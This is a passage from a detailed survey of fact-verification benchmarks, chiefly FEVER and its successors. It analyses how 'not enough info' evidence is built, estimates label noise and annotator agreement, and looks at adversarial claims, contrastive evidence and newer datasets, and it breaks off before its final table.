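|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.847 | 0.793 | 96.3% | 0.532 |
| After placeholders | 1.000 | 0.054 | 1.1% | 0.645 |
| After hard mixture | 0.920 | 0.834 | 90.0% | 0.784 |
| After balanced mixture | 0.955 | 0.817 | 85.6% | 0.795 |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen recognised 52 of the 54 insufficient passages. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples with placeholder evidence almost erased this ability, and the model then recognised only 3 out of a possible 270 across five runs.

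The 96.3% result somewhat overstates the original model's ability, because the model answered NEI too readily. It gave that label to 45.3% of the claims in the main tests, although NEI was correct for only 34.5%, and it missed many refuted claims. The balanced mixture reduced its NEI answers to 34.3% and greatly improved its score on refuted claims. The model was therefore better at the task as a whole, even though its result on the 54 passages fell by about ten points.

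Mixed training also helped DeBERTa, but the mixture had to include hard evidence:

| DeBERTa's training mixture | Placeholder | Random | Near-miss | Cited | NEI answers on the 54 checked passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder, random, position-biased | 0.989 | 0.960 | 0.379 | 0.273 | 17.8% |
| Near-miss, cited | 0.754 | 0.694 | 0.662 | 0.652 | 77.0% |
| All five | 0.903 | 0.901 | 0.802 | 0.803 | 91.5% |

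The mixture of all five did best even on near-miss and cited evidence. This may be partly because it had more training examples, since Qiu and colleagues built the mixtures by combining whole versions of the dataset. With Qwen, they kept the number of examples fixed, and the two mixtures that contained hard evidence performed about equally well.

Qwen is the only large language model they fine-tuned. They had meant to include Llama-3.1-8B but dropped it because its answers changed too much with the order of the labels in the prompt. It is unclear whether the much stronger models of late 2026 would lose the ability as easily after fine-tuning. Researchers often test such models by prompting alone, which avoids the problem.

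### Does this happen on FEVER too?

Qiu and colleagues ran a small check on FEVER, using part of the dataset and simple classifiers based on features such as word frequencies. The classifier trained on placeholders scored 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on both near-miss and random evidence, as on SciFact. The other classifiers also did poorly on near-miss evidence, scoring 0.373 after training on near-misses and 0.414 after training on random sentences. The check therefore confirms that classifiers trained on placeholders learn a useless shortcut, but it doesn't show that training on near-misses would fix this on FEVER. Nobody checked by hand whether FEVER's near-misses were really insufficient.

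A second check used HoVer, a dataset of claims that need facts from several Wikipedia pages, with one necessary fact removed from the evidence. A classifier trained on placeholders never identified the evidence as insufficient, while one trained on evidence with missing facts reached an F1 of 0.835. For example, with one fact missing, the placeholder classifier gave a 98% probability that the evidence supported the claim that Brett Herron's team plays in two particular rugby competitions.

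The strongest evidence from FEVER itself is still the 2018 comparison, which used a neural network and the full task. It shows the same kind of failure in a milder form, since a classifier has to use the text when the evidence is random sentences. A high score in the gold-evidence setting, including the 99.7% result, is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can abstain, unless it is clear what text came with the NEI claims.

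### Do models notice one missing detail?

Atanasova and colleagues created examples of insufficient evidence by removing information from sufficient evidence. They trained BERT and two of its variants, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on FEVER and two other datasets, and selected supported and refuted claims that all three models labelled correctly. A program then deleted a sentence or an optional phrase from the evidence. For example, the claim "North Vietnam existed from 1945 to 1978" was paired with a sentence giving 1976 as the end date. Deleting the clause with the dates leaves only the information that North Vietnam was a state in Southeast Asia.

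Deleting a phrase does not always make the evidence insufficient, so three people judged whether each shortened text was still sufficient. The resulting test set, SufficientFacts, contains 1,000 cases where all three models still classified the evidence as sufficient, 1,000 where all three predicted NEI, and 1,000 where they disagreed.

When all three models answered NEI, people agreed with them in 972 cases, but when all three considered the evidence sufficient, people disagreed in 430. These models' NEI answers were far more trustworthy than their verdicts. On FEVER claims, the models failed to notice deleted sentences more often than deleted phrases. Where all three had accepted evidence with a sentence removed, people judged it insufficient in 119 of 200 cases, compared with 51 of 200 where a phrase was removed. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the models struggled to combine facts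 from several sentences.

The type of phrase removed also made a big difference. The models detected a missing date 63% of the time but a missing adverbial modifier only 21% of the time. One claim was that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. Without the word "heavily", the evidence still establishes that he revised the screenplay, and a reader could easily overlook the difference. A missing date is usually more obvious.

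Atanasova and colleagues took the same number of cases from each of the three groups, however common each group was. This affects every percentage, so the 21% and 63% are not the rates to expect in ordinary use. The order of the phrase types probably means more than the percentages.

The models did much better when the evidence belonged to a different claim or was missing entirely than when it was nearly complete. When Atanasova and colleagues replaced each claim's evidence with the most similar-looking evidence from a different claim, the models trained on FEVER answered NEI 82% to 85% of the time. With no evidence at all, they answered NEI for more than 96% of the FEVER claims in SufficientFacts.

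In some examples, the correct label is also artificial. One claim was that Jean-Jacques Dessalines, the Haitian revolutionary leader, was born in October 2017, and the only evidence was that he defeated a French army at the Battle of Vertières. Anyone who knows that the battle took place in 1803 would reject the claim, but the correct label is NEI because the passage gives no date and the rules exclude outside knowledge. RoBERTa answered "supported", which is wrong with or without outside knowledge.

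To train models to notice gaps, Atanasova and colleagues added new examples made from the existing ones. Each started from a claim with its gold evidence:

- If they deleted a phrase and the other two models then answered NEI, the shortened text became an NEI example.
- If they added a similar but uninformative sentence from the same page, the label stayed the same.
- The uninformative sentence alone became another NEI example.

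This last kind is near-miss evidence and needs no human labelling. The FEVER models' macro-F1 rose from 59–63 to 67–70 on SufficientFacts, but by only about half a point on ordinary FEVER claims with gold evidence. FEVER's usual test therefore barely measures whether a model has become better at noticing missing evidence.

### Is the label worth keeping?

A system that can't answer NEI has to call every claim supported or refuted, even when its search has failed. This matters most for new claims, which reliable sources may not have covered yet. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that a model that recognises insufficient evidence could withhold its verdict in such cases, or show people which gaps they need to fill. Dropping the NEI claims, as KILT does, is simpler, but the resulting two-way score can't measure either ability. The problems with NEI are therefore a reason to test it better, and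 there are several proposals for doing so.

Aly and colleagues required evidence for NEI claims in FEVEROUS. Annotators recorded the most relevant information they could find, even though it did not settle the claim. A system must return that evidence to score, so a program that always answers NEI gets no credit for the label alone. This requirement made the label much harder to predict. With the gold evidence supplied, RoBERTa's F1 was 0.89 for "supported" and 0.87 for "refuted" but only 0.05 for NEI. The NEI score rose to 0.34 after training on other inference datasets and on extra NEI examples, which Aly and colleagues made by removing a sentence or a table from complete evidence.

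These low scores partly reflect a shortage of training examples, since only 3% of the training claims were NEI, and not just the difficulty of judging whether evidence is sufficient. The scoring can also penalize a system that correctly judges the evidence insufficient, because many different sentences can fail to settle a claim and the system may not return the same ones as the annotator.

Qiu and colleagues propose changing how results are reported instead. Researchers would state where the evidence for each NEI claim came from, give a separate score for each kind of evidence, including the worst, and report how often the system wrongly answers "supported" or "refuted" when the evidence is insufficient. At a minimum, they want researchers to include one easy kind of evidence, such as placeholders, to expose shortcuts, and one kind of related but insufficient evidence that people have checked.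 They also recommend matching the evidence to what the system's own search would return.

FEVER's full task already meets this last recommendation, because the same search supplies the evidence for all three labels. A researcher who wants to test only the final step could do the same by giving the classifier retrieved sentences for every claim. Somebody would then have to check whether the search had found enough evidence for each supported or refuted claim, and relabel as NEI any claim for which it had not.

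## How many FEVER labels are wrong or disputable?

About 2% of FEVER's labels are probably plain mistakes, known as label noise, although the share could be anywhere from under 1% to over 4%. Some other labels belong to ambiguous claims that careful readers can judge differently, and nobody has measured that share well. Both problems limit what a high score can mean, because a system that judged every claim correctly would still lose a point wherever the label was wrong.

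FEVER's designers checked their data in four ways, and the organisers of the 2018 competition, mostly the same people, added a fifth:

| Check | Claims | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Five annotators label the same claim | 7,506 | Fleiss kappa of 0.6841 |
| Experts look for all the evidence | 2,079 | Annotators had recorded 72.36% of it |
| Designers review finished examples | 227 | 91.2% fully right, 4 wrong labels |
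| Designers review their first system's errors | 961 | 13 wrong labels, 210 cases of valid evidence that nobody had recorded |
| Volunteers recheck competition claims | 618 | 90 wrong labels |

### Which claims did annotators remove?

Annotators could reject claims as well as label them, so FEVER contains fewer ambiguous claims than its writers produced. Thorne and colleagues report that annotators flagged 6.63% of claims as vague or ambiguous and skipped 1.01%, and that 2.11% contained typos. In the later thesis, Thorne gives lower figures (5.5% vague, 1.8% with typos) and does not explain the difference.

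Annotators typically rejected claims such as "Chris Evans worked" and "Sons of Anarchy premiered", which writers had produced when asked to make a claim more general. Any sentence about a job would support the first. Substituting a dissimilar item produced the most unusable claims. For example, one writer replaced "truck" with "cat" in a claim about articulated trucks. Annotators flagged 12.4% of claims altered this way as ambiguous, compared with 1.6% of unaltered claims. They also agreed among themselves to flag claims with words such as "many", "rarely" or "famous".

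This filtering should have made the remaining labels more reliable. But it also means, as Thorne acknowledges, that a system trained on FEVER never learns to recognise a claim that nobody could check.

### How often did annotators agree?

For 7,506 claims, about 4% of the total, five different people each chose a label. Thorne and colleagues report a Fleiss kappa of 0.6841, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. SNLI's annotators reached 0.7, but their task was easier because they did not have to find the evidence.

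A short calculation turns kappa into something closer to an accuracy, the share of pairs of annotators who agree. If *P*<sub>o</sub> is that share and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>), so *P*<sub>o</sub> = *P*<sub>e</sub> + κ(1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

The chance term is the sum of the squared label shares. The designers do not report those shares for the 7,506 claims, but in the training set 55.0% of claims are supported, 20.5% refuted and 24.5% NEI. If the sample had the same mix:

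*P*<sub>e</sub> = 0.550² + 0.205² + 0.245² ≈ 0.405

*P*<sub>o</sub> = 0.405 + 0.6841 × 0.595 ≈ 0.812

Two annotators would therefore agree on about 81% of claims. If the labels were equally common, as they are in the test set, the same kappa would correspond to 79% agreement.

Pairwise agreement does not set an upper limit on system accuracy. Either of two fallible annotators can cause a disagreement, whereas a system's score depends on only one fallible label per claim. So although the best published label accuracies on the full task are also near 80%, this does not show that systems have reached the limit set by the labels.

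Suppose each annotator picks the right label with probability *a*, independently of the others, and divides any mistakes evenly between the two wrong labels. Two annotators then agree with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² / 2

This comes to 81% when *a* is about 90%, so a perfect system would match about 90% of these annotators' labels. Real mistakes are not independent either. If annotators share a habit, a system trained on their labels can learn it and score even higher. RoBERTa scores 88.93% with gold evidence, well above 81%.

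### How many labels are plainly wrong?

The most direct evidence comes from 227 finished examples that the designers reviewed themselves. Two people checked each one against the full guidelines and settled their disagreements in a chatroom. The published percentages imply roughly this breakdown:

| Result | Examples |
|---|---|
| Everything right | 207 |
| Right label, insufficient evidence | 9 |
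| Mistake in the claim itself, such as a typo | 7 |
| Wrong label | 4 |

Four in 227 is 1.8%, but a sample this small leaves a lot of uncertainty. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for small proportions, gives a 95% range for the true rate. With *p* = 4/227, *n* = 227 and *z* = 1.96, it is

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

or 0.7% to 4.4%. Among the 19,998 competition claims, that would be between about 140 and 890 wrong labels.

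The designers also examined 961 claims on which their first system had given the wrong label or the wrong evidence. Thirteen of these claims (1.4%) had a wrong label in the dataset, with a 95% range of 0.8% to 2.3%. The sample was not random, since a wrong label can make a correct answer look like a failure. But the system failed on 68% of its test claims, so its failures were not an unusual group, and the two checks roughly agree. The designers also found 11 claims that could be checked without evidence because they were true by definition or contradicted themselves.

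Both checks probably missed some mistakes. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) points out that verifying an existing answer is very different from producing it independently. Reviewers may accept a defensible label that they would not have chosen. That could explain much of the gap between the 2% of wrong labels found here and the 10% implied by the simple model of annotator agreement, which counts every disagreement as somebody's mistake.

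Some labels are clearly wrong. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) gives an example from VitaminC, a dataset related to FEVER. The claim was that the British government and the NHS had set up a coronavirus isolation facility at Arrowe Park Hospital. The evidence states exactly that, but the original label was negative. A language model gave the claim a 99% probability of being consistent with the evidence, and human experts then corrected the label.

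### Are NEI labels less reliable?

An NEI label is wrong if the annotator overlooked evidence. The 23 teams in the competition in effect searched Wikipedia again, which tested how often this had happened.

At least one system had failed on 18,846 of the 19,998 claims. The organisers sampled from these, favouring claims that many systems had failed. For each claim, they then sampled the sentences that systems had returned, favouring the higher-scoring systems. Volunteers from the teams and three organisers judged whether the sentences supported or refuted the claim, following the original guidelines. When Thorne and colleagues published the results, the volunteers had made 1,003 judgements on 618 claims. They had found:

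- 308 new sets of evidence for supported and refuted claims, 280 of them single sentences
- 3 supported or refuted claims with the wrong label
- 87 NEI claims that should have been supported (44) or refuted (43)

The organisers used this work to add evidence to the test set, so that later systems could get credit for it. They say the 87 claims need new labels, but do not report how relabelling would have changed the ranking.

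Of the 90 wrong labels, 87 were NEI. The errors make up 15% of the rechecked claims, but that rate does not apply to the whole test set, because the organisers favoured claims that systems had got wrong, and a wrong label makes many systems appear wrong. The 87 errors suggest that at least 1.3% of the competition's 6,666 NEI claims were mislabelled, though this minimum depends on the judgement of volunteers, some of whom belonged to teams whose systems had returned the evidence.

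Experts had trouble with NEI too. Thorne reports that for about 200 of the 2,079 claims in the expert check, ordinary annotators recorded evidence that the experts had not. The experts had labelled most of these claims NEI. So on roughly 5% of claims or more, the experts, who had unlimited time, chose a different label from the annotators, who were advised to take two or three minutes. Either the experts missed evidence or the annotators accepted evidence that was insufficient.

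Labels are also disputable in HealthFC, a dataset of medical claims. For *A Systematic Survey of Claim Verification* (Zerong, Li and colleagues, 2025), two annotators relabelled 50 of its claims. They agreed with each other on 76% of the claims, and each agreed with the published labels on 76%. Half the claims were originally labelled NEI (not enough information), but these accounted for 10 of one annotator's 12 disagreements with the published labels and 8 of the other's 12. According to one passage, only 5 in 100 people benefited from antibiotics, and the annotators differed on how far that supported a claim that antibiotics speed up healing.

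The 227 examples came from all of FEVER, where 26% of claims are NEI. In the test set 33% are, so if NEI labels are less reliable, label noise in the test set is probably a little higher than the 1.8% estimate.

There appears to be no later published recheck of FEVER's labels even as large as the competition's. Cost may be one reason. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) spent about $7.50 per claim to have three professional annotators label claims from scratch. At that price, relabelling the competition claims would cost about $150,000, although FEVER's claims are short and should take less work.

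### How much valid evidence did annotators leave out?

In the expert check, five experienced annotators searched all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could serve as evidence. Ordinary annotators had recorded 72.36% of the sentences the experts found, and 95.42% of the sentences ordinary annotators recorded were also on the experts' list.

For most claims, the annotators had recorded all the evidence the experts found, but a few claims had very long lists of evidence, so the 28% is not the share of claims that lack evidence. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", the experts added 34 sentences, most of them about individual films. The ordinary annotators had recorded a minimal set, and their guidelines told them to tick only the first of several equally relevant entries, such as those in a list of films.

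Systems lose points on the FEVER score when they find valid evidence that nobody recorded. Of 961 failures by the designers' first system, 210 (21.85%) were cases where it had found such evidence. The system failed on 68.13% of test claims, so full credit for these cases would have raised its FEVER score of 31.87% by at most 0.2185 × 68.13, or about 15 points. The real gain would have been smaller, because the system had also mislabelled some of these claims.

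Stronger systems have much less to gain. BEVERS's FEVER score is only 2.54 points below its label accuracy, so missing evidence can account for at most that much.

### What would a perfect system score?

If 1.8% of the labels are wrong, a system that judged every claim correctly would have a label accuracy of 98.2%. Across the 95% range for the error rate, that accuracy would be between 95.6% and 99.3%. The system's FEVER score would be somewhat lower, since it could return valid evidence sentences that no annotator had recorded.

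A system can beat this ceiling only by matching wrong labels. On 1,800 typical claims, about 32 labels would be wrong, yet the system behind the 99.7% result disagreed with at most eight. A score that high suggests one of the following:

- The test claims happened to be cleaner than the rest of FEVER.
- The evidence or its format gave away the recorded label.
- The system had seen the test labels during training.
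- The wrong labels followed a pattern that the system had learned from similar mistakes in the training set.

A high score cannot show which of these happened, but none of them would mean that the system was better at checking claims.

### Can label errors change which system wins?

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong or disputable labels in 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, including HoVer and SciFact but not FEVER. Each example has one of two labels, depending on whether a document supports a statement.

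The researchers started by filtering the examples. A language model removed statements that it considered ambiguous or impossible to verify, about 42% of the total, and a simple word-matching program removed another 3% that nearly copied the document. The next steps looked for wrong labels:

1. Four language models judged the remaining examples. At least one model disagreed with the benchmark's label on 40% of them.
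2. Another language model assessed the reasoning behind these verdicts for completeness, coherence and faithfulness. It approved the reasoning on all three counts for 344 examples.
3. Two of the researchers examined each of the 344. They judged whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about the example was debatable.

| Outcome | Examples | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's label wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
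| Ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| Language model wrong | 68 | 3.9% |
| Not inspected | 1,405 | 80.3% |

The two people who examined each example initially agreed only 52.4% of the time, and the team reviewed many of the disagreements before settling the categories. Missing context was the most common source of ambiguity (38%), followed by wording with several meanings (30%) and facts a reader might not know (20%). One case depended on whether a reader knew that "Red Devils" and "United" were the same football club, much like FEVER's claim about David Beckham.

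Seo and colleagues corrected the 117 wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, which left a set of 1,590 called ClearFacts. They put the ambiguous ones in a separate set, GrayFacts. These are the top five models before and after the clean-up, ranked by macro-F1:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
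| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning version | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning version | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

All of these models are now well behind the best. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically to verify facts, fell from second place to fifth. It had been 0.7 points ahead of o1, a much more capable general model, but ended up 4.2 points behind.

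The change in ranking shows how much a few hundred examples can matter, but the selection method may have exaggerated the change. The researchers inspected a label only if a general-purpose language model gave a different answer, so every correction moved a label towards that model's answer. They left the four models used for this out of the ranking, but OpenAI made both o1 and two of the four, and similar models tend to give similar answers. Such corrections would help MiniCheck less. The same effect appears on GrayFacts, where o1 scored 9.4 and MiniCheck 30.9 with the original labels, both far below the 50 or so expected from guessing.

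The inspection would also have missed any wrong label that matched all four models' answers, so 6.7% is probably a minimum for this sample. Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined 16% to the full datasets, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the examples. The figure applies even less to FEVER, whose claims are shorter and usually need only one sentence of evidence. The method would suit FEVER well, because people had to examine fewer than 20% of the examples.

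### Is disagreement always a mistake?

Disagreement can also reveal something about the claim. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset of about 11,000 claims based on yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine. Two of FEVER's designers were on the team. Five annotators judged each Wikipedia section that seemed to contain evidence.

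The annotators' Fleiss kappa was only 0.361. For article introductions alone, as in FEVER, it was 0.522, still well below FEVER's 0.684. Carelessness cannot explain much of this disagreement. The researchers reviewed samples of the work and found that annotators had broken the guidelines in about 3.2% of tasks, but annotators had disagreed on up to 37% of sections.

Many of these claims left out a condition. For example, a passage about the UK supports "The legal drinking age is 18", while one about the USA refutes it. For 15% of claims, some sections supported the claim and others refuted it. A single label would hide this conflict, even if every annotator had read the evidence correctly.

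In 2021, the team still used a statistical program to reduce the five answers to one label, and dropped the most uncertain 5% of cases. In 2024, Glockner and colleagues released a new version, AmbiFC, which treats disagreement as information about the claim. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that training should do the same. If three of five annotators choose "supported" and two choose NEI, a model should learn to give those labels probabilities of 60% and 40%. On three datasets, models trained this way were at least as accurate as ordinary ones, and their probabilities were 32% closer to the annotators' answers by a standard measure.

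*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) reports a related result for natural language inference. Individual annotators could recognise when a sentence was ambiguous, and the ambiguity explained much of the variation in their labels. Annotators may therefore disagree because a text has several meanings, not just because they differ from one another.

Claims also often omit the time they refer to. Niwa and colleagues compared their benchmark with 14 others, including FEVER, and found that none of the 14 recorded a date at which its labels were meant to be true. FEVER's fixed copy of Wikipedia supplies a date indirectly, but the annotators called their procedure "time-insensitive". They accepted "Neil Armstrong is an astronaut" although he had died in 2012, and refuted the claim that he was an astronaut in 2013.

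Not every disagreement is informative, though. If one annotator finds the sentence that settles a claim and four overlook it, the one who found it is right. Niwa and colleagues therefore rank a "supported" or "refuted" judgement above NEI, since it comes with evidence that others can check. They use a majority vote only when annotators disagree about whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. FEVER could apply such a rule only to the small share of claims that several people labelled.

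### Which way do wrong labels move a score?

Random mistakes lower the score of a system that judges claims on the evidence. Suppose a system is right on a share *a* of claims, a share *e* of labels are wrong, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. The system matches a wrong label only when it happens to make the same mistake, so its measured accuracy is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*/2

With *e* at 1.8%, this gives:

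| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of apparent errors that are really label errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78.8% | 7% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 14% |
| 95% | 93.4% | 25% |
| 99% | 97.3% | 64% |

Label noise is a minor problem for a system scoring near 80%, but it causes most of the remaining measured errors for a system that is nearly always right. Wrong "Not Enough Info" (NEI) labels particularly penalize systems with good search, which lose a point when they find evidence that the annotator missed.

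Systematic mistakes can instead raise scores. Suppose annotators often labelled claims like "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted on evidence that was too weak under the guidelines. A system trained on their labels could learn to do the same, and would then score higher than one that followed the guidelines. Testing would not reveal the mistake, because the same annotators labelled the test set.

Correct labels do not remove every such advantage. Schulte and colleagues note that accurate annotation matters less if the claims themselves are biased, as with the many refuted claims that contain "not".

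## Do systems that do well on FEVER do well on other claims?

Systems that do well on FEVER often don't do well on other claims. In one comparison, four open language models each labelled 80% of a sample of FEVER claims correctly, but their accuracy differed on other claims. It ranged from 62% to 80% on claims written to trick FEVER systems, and from 56% to 72% on real claims from fact-checking organisations.

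A system may score lower on another benchmark because it is weaker than it looked on FEVER, because the new claims are harder, because the labels mean something different, or because more of the labels are wrong. The most informative comparisons therefore change one thing at a time, such as the training data or the evidence.

### Claims written to defeat FEVER systems

FEVER's designers held a second competition in 2019, described in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019). "Builders" submitted systems for the original task. "Breakers" then tried to make those systems fail by writing up to 1,000 new claims each, with equal numbers of the three labels. Breakers could test 50 claims at a time, twice a day, on eight systems: three new ones, the top four from 2018 and the designers' baseline.

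The organisers checked whether each breaker's claims were grammatical, correctly labelled and within FEVER's guidelines. The share that passed is the attack's correctness rate, *c<sub>a</sub>*. If *f<sub>s,a</sub>* is the FEVER score of system *s* on attack *a*, then

potency of *a* = *c<sub>a</sub>* × (average of 1 − *f<sub>s,a</sub>* over all systems)

resilience of *s* = (sum of *c<sub>a</sub>* × *f<sub>s,a</sub>* over all attacks) / (sum of *c<sub>a</sub>* over all attacks)

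Potency is the systems' average loss on an attack's claims (100% minus their FEVER score), multiplied by the attack's correctness rate. Resilience measures how well a system holds up against the attacks. The most potent qualifying attack, from the team TMLab, had a correctness rate of 84.81% and a potency of 66.83%, which means the systems averaged a FEVER score of only 21% on its claims. Another team's claims were just as hard, but a third of them failed the correctness check, which reduced the attack's potency to 51.54%.

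| System | FEVER score, original claims | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| DOMLIN | 68.46% | 35.82% |
| CUNLP | 67.08% | 32.92% |
| UNC-NLP, 2018 winner | 64.21% | 30.47% |
| UCLMR | 62.52% | 35.83% |
| Athene | 61.58% | 25.35% |
| GPLSI | 58.07% | 19.63% |
| Papelo | 57.36% | 37.31% |
| Designers' baseline | 27.45% | 11.06% |

On average, the systems lost about half their score. Papelo had the second-lowest FEVER score and the highest resilience. If every attack was balanced as the rules required, a program that labelled every claim NEI would have had a resilience of about 33%, higher than that of five of the eight systems.

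Some kinds of attack worked much better than others. These are averages over the eight systems, for claims that passed the check:

| Attack | Claims | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the sizes of regions | 38 | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Several reasoning steps involving dates | 24 | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| Rewritten dates | 94 | 34.2% | 27.5% |
| Replaced words | 71 | 29.1% | 28.9% |
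| Facts from several pages | 130 | 51.6% | 31.5% |
| Claims generated by a language model | 44 | 40.6% | 38.1% |
| Added phrases | 20 | 55.6% | 55.6% |

The date attack changed "in 2001" to "4 years before 2005", which a person can easily work out. On claims that needed facts from several pages, label accuracy was 20 points higher than the FEVER score, so the systems often picked the right label without finding all the evidence.

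The breakers looked for claims that the systems would get wrong, so large losses were almost guaranteed, and resilience doesn't estimate how often a system fails on ordinary claims. The labels, the copy of Wikipedia and the scoring hadn't changed, so they can't explain the losses, although some faulty claims may have added to them.

Only one team, CUNLP, tried to fix its system. The team added arithmetic rules for dates and improved the search for evidence on claims that need several pages, which raised the system's resilience to 36.61%.

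### Does the verdict change when the evidence does?

*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) introduced VitaminC, a dataset of nearly 490,000 claim-evidence pairs that applies the idea of the symmetric test set on a much larger scale. About two thirds of the pairs come from real edits to Wikipedia that changed a fact. For each edit, annotators wrote one claim that only the old sentence supports and, where possible, another that only the new one supports.

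For example, one edit updated the sales of Toyota's Prius cars:

| | Old sentence: 4.7 million sold, 66.8% of Toyota's sales | New sentence: 5.264 million sold, 65.4% of Toyota's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 million sold, over 65.5% of sales | Supported | Refuted |
| More than 5 million sold, under 65.5% of sales | Refuted | Supported |

The two sentences are nearly identical, and neither contains the figures 5 million or 65.5%. Counting shared words doesn't help here, nor does memorizing how many cars Toyota sold, so a classifier has to compare the numbers.

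The other third of the pairs use invented edits to the evidence for FEVER claims. The researchers trained the same network, ALBERT-xlarge, on different data and gave it the evidence in every test:

| Trained on | FEVER | FEVER 2.0, supported and refuted only | VitaminC, invented edits | VitaminC, real edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.5% | 72.6% | 84.2% | 58.6% |
| VitaminC | 76.0% | 82.5% | 93.8% | 88.6% |
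| Both | 96.1% | 80.9% | 94.0% | 88.9% |

The classifier trained on FEVER was almost perfect on FEVER, but on real edits it did only eight points better than a program that always answers "supported". It changed its verdict only 65% of the time when it was given FEVER claims with contrasting evidence. It scored 72.6% on the adversarial FEVER 2.0 claims, so those claims lowered accuracy even when a system didn't have to search for evidence.

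(The 96.5% is well above RoBERTa's 88.93% with gold evidence. The researchers chose their own text for the NEI claims, which may explain part of the difference.)

This comparison is stronger evidence than most because only the training data changed. The same network reached nearly 89% after training on VitaminC, so neither its size nor bad labels can explain most of the shortfall when it scored 58.6%. Adding VitaminC to the FEVER training data lowered its FEVER score by only 0.4 points. The classifier trained on both was far better at following the evidence, but FEVER's own test would have shown no reason to prefer it.

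Some of the fall probably comes from differences in how the two datasets pair claims with evidence. A classifier trained only on VitaminC also does worse on FEVER, where it scores 76.0%. In VitaminC, the evidence for a "not enough information" claim is often a sentence that is almost sufficient. For FEVER's claims with that label, the researchers used random sentences from the page that best matched each claim's words. ALBERT is also a small network from 2019, and current language models should be much better at comparing figures.

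### Longer claims and tables

FEVEROUS, the 2021 successor to FEVER, still uses Wikipedia and the same three labels but makes the evidence much harder to find. Its claims average 25 words instead of 9, and the evidence can be anywhere in an article, including in tables. One claim gives the screenwriter of the film *Red Sundown*, the author of the original story and three of that author's pen names. Checking it requires two table cells from one page and a sentence from another.

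Aly and colleagues built a baseline that both chose the right label and found complete evidence for 18% of the test claims. It found complete evidence for only 29%, so perfect labelling couldn't have raised its score above that. When given the gold evidence, its classifier recognised supported and refuted claims about as well as similar classifiers do on FEVER, so the baseline scored low mostly because it failed to find the evidence.

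FEVEROUS also requires evidence for "not enough information" (NEI) answers, and its labels are much harder to predict from the wording of the claims than FEVER's. A BERT classifier that saw only the claims scored 58%, compared with 56% for always choosing the most common label.

Later systems score much higher. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, Chen and Li (2026) tested four trained classifiers on the 7,890 development claims, using evidence found by two systems, DCUF (2022) and UnifEE (2023). The average score was 32.41% with DCUF's evidence and 42.02% with UnifEE's, while label accuracy rose only from 68.09% to 70.05%.

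To find out where the gain came from, they kept the labels a classifier had chosen with one system's evidence and scored them together with the other's:

| Classifier read evidence from | Scored with DCUF's evidence | Scored with UnifEE's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DCUF | 32.41% | 40.33% |
| UnifEE | 32.94% | 42.02% |

The labels stay the same across each row, but the score rises by 7.92 points in the top row and 9.08 in the bottom row. The average, 8.5 points, is 88% of the total gain, so most of this progress on FEVEROUS came from finding evidence. The classifiers never answered NEI, so they got no points for the 501 claims with that label.

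### Real claims and the 2025 competition

*OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AVeriTeC contains 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. The annotators wrote their evidence as questions and answers based on web pages and had a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking". False claims made in the real world also often lack any source that contradicts them.

The organisers of the FEVER workshop held a competition on 1,000 unseen AVeriTeC claims in 2025. Systems had to use open models, run on a single modest graphics card and take no more than a minute per claim. To earn a point, a system had to give the right label and return evidence close enough to the annotators'. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), which describes the winning system, reprints the results under two ways of measuring "close enough":

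| System | Old score, based on wording | New score, based on evidence covered |
|---|---|---|
| AIC CTU | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| HUMANE | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| yellow flash | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| FZIGOT | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| EFC | 0.49 | 0.20 |

Under the old measure, the winner would have come fourth of these five, and the system in last place would have come first. Both columns cover the same claims and systems, so the difference in ranking can only come from the method of comparing evidence. Comparing the winner's 0.33 with a FEVER score of 78% therefore does not show that systems are less than half as good on real claims.

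### GPT-5.4 and OpenFC on six benchmarks

Wang and colleagues tested newer models on six benchmarks, using the open web. Their own system, OpenFC, is based on Qwen3-8B, a small language model that they trained to decide when to search, which pages to read and when to stop. They trained OpenFC on claims from three of the six benchmarks. Its search tool blocked fact-checking sites and any page published after the claim.

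The second column below is the accuracy of always giving the most common label, worked out from the published label counts or from the models' results for each label:

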